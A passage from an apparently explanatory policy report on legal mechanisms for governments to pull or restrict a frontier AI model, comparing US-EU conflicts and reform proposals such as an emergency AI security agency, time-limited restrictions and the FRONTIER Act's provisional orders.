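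The reverse case is easier for a developer. If the Commission requested a withdrawal that the US government opposed, the developer could leave the European market without breaking any American law, and the dispute would be between governments. In 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and he could do so again. The Commission might hesitate to act against a popular American model on disputed evidence if it expected a trade war.

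The two governments could place conflicting demands on a developer if the Commission wanted to test the model before deciding. The Commission can demand access to the weights, but under an export-control letter like the one in June, the developer would need a licence to share them with the Commission's officials. Until the Commerce Department granted one, the developer could face a fine in Europe for refusing and criminal penalties in the United States for complying.

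### How would reformers change the rules?

Most reformers object to how the government handled Fable 5, even if they disagree about how dangerous the model was. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, calls on Congress to create an independent AI security agency with its own emergency power. After a 72-hour review of any credible and acute threat, the agency could order a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless it published a written decision within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and some monitoring, while a more serious one could require limits on who had access.

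The Atlantic Council would divide the work among existing agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only after a written CAISI finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congress would be told of the finding within 48 hours, and the restriction would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The harm standard would have prevented the June order, at least on the public evidence, but it could also make officials wait until a dangerous model had hurt people. Rasser's test allows earlier action, but his agency would need far more resources than CAISI, which he says has roughly 30 staff.

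Neither plan would settle the Friday-evening example quickly. A 72-hour review that began at 6 p.m. on Friday would end at 6 p.m. on Monday. It would still be valuable because someone other than the developer would have examined the logs by then.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and what would justify it. The current proposals support their complaint. Lieu would give the power to Homeland Security, Obernolte and Trahan to Commerce, and California to state officials, each with a different test for using it. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, writing in TechRadar, thinks a general switch is the wrong tool and wants companies to learn to revoke one agent's access without disturbing anything else. Revoking access is the best first step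 on Friday evening, but it is not enough if the fault is in the model.

The Cato Institute is more worried about the government. It argues that much of what people do with AI is expression that the First Amendment protects, and that a president could call a model dangerous to punish a developer for being "too woke" or spreading misinformation. Rasser answers that officials already have this leverage, so a law with clear limits would reduce it. He is probably right about a narrow law, but a vague one could increase that leverage, because a president could also cite Congress's approval.

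Cato, Rasser and the Atlantic Council all want the government to act under known criteria and explain its decisions, and all three object to a process that took place in private. They differ mainly on how much power an official should have once those limits exist. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, pausing all advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public.

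The FRONTIER Act adopts many of the limits that these critics want. The bill would require the Secretary to give reasons, state what the developer must do to have the order lifted, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore take a model offline for more than twice as long as the June controls lasted, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend the evidence before a judge.
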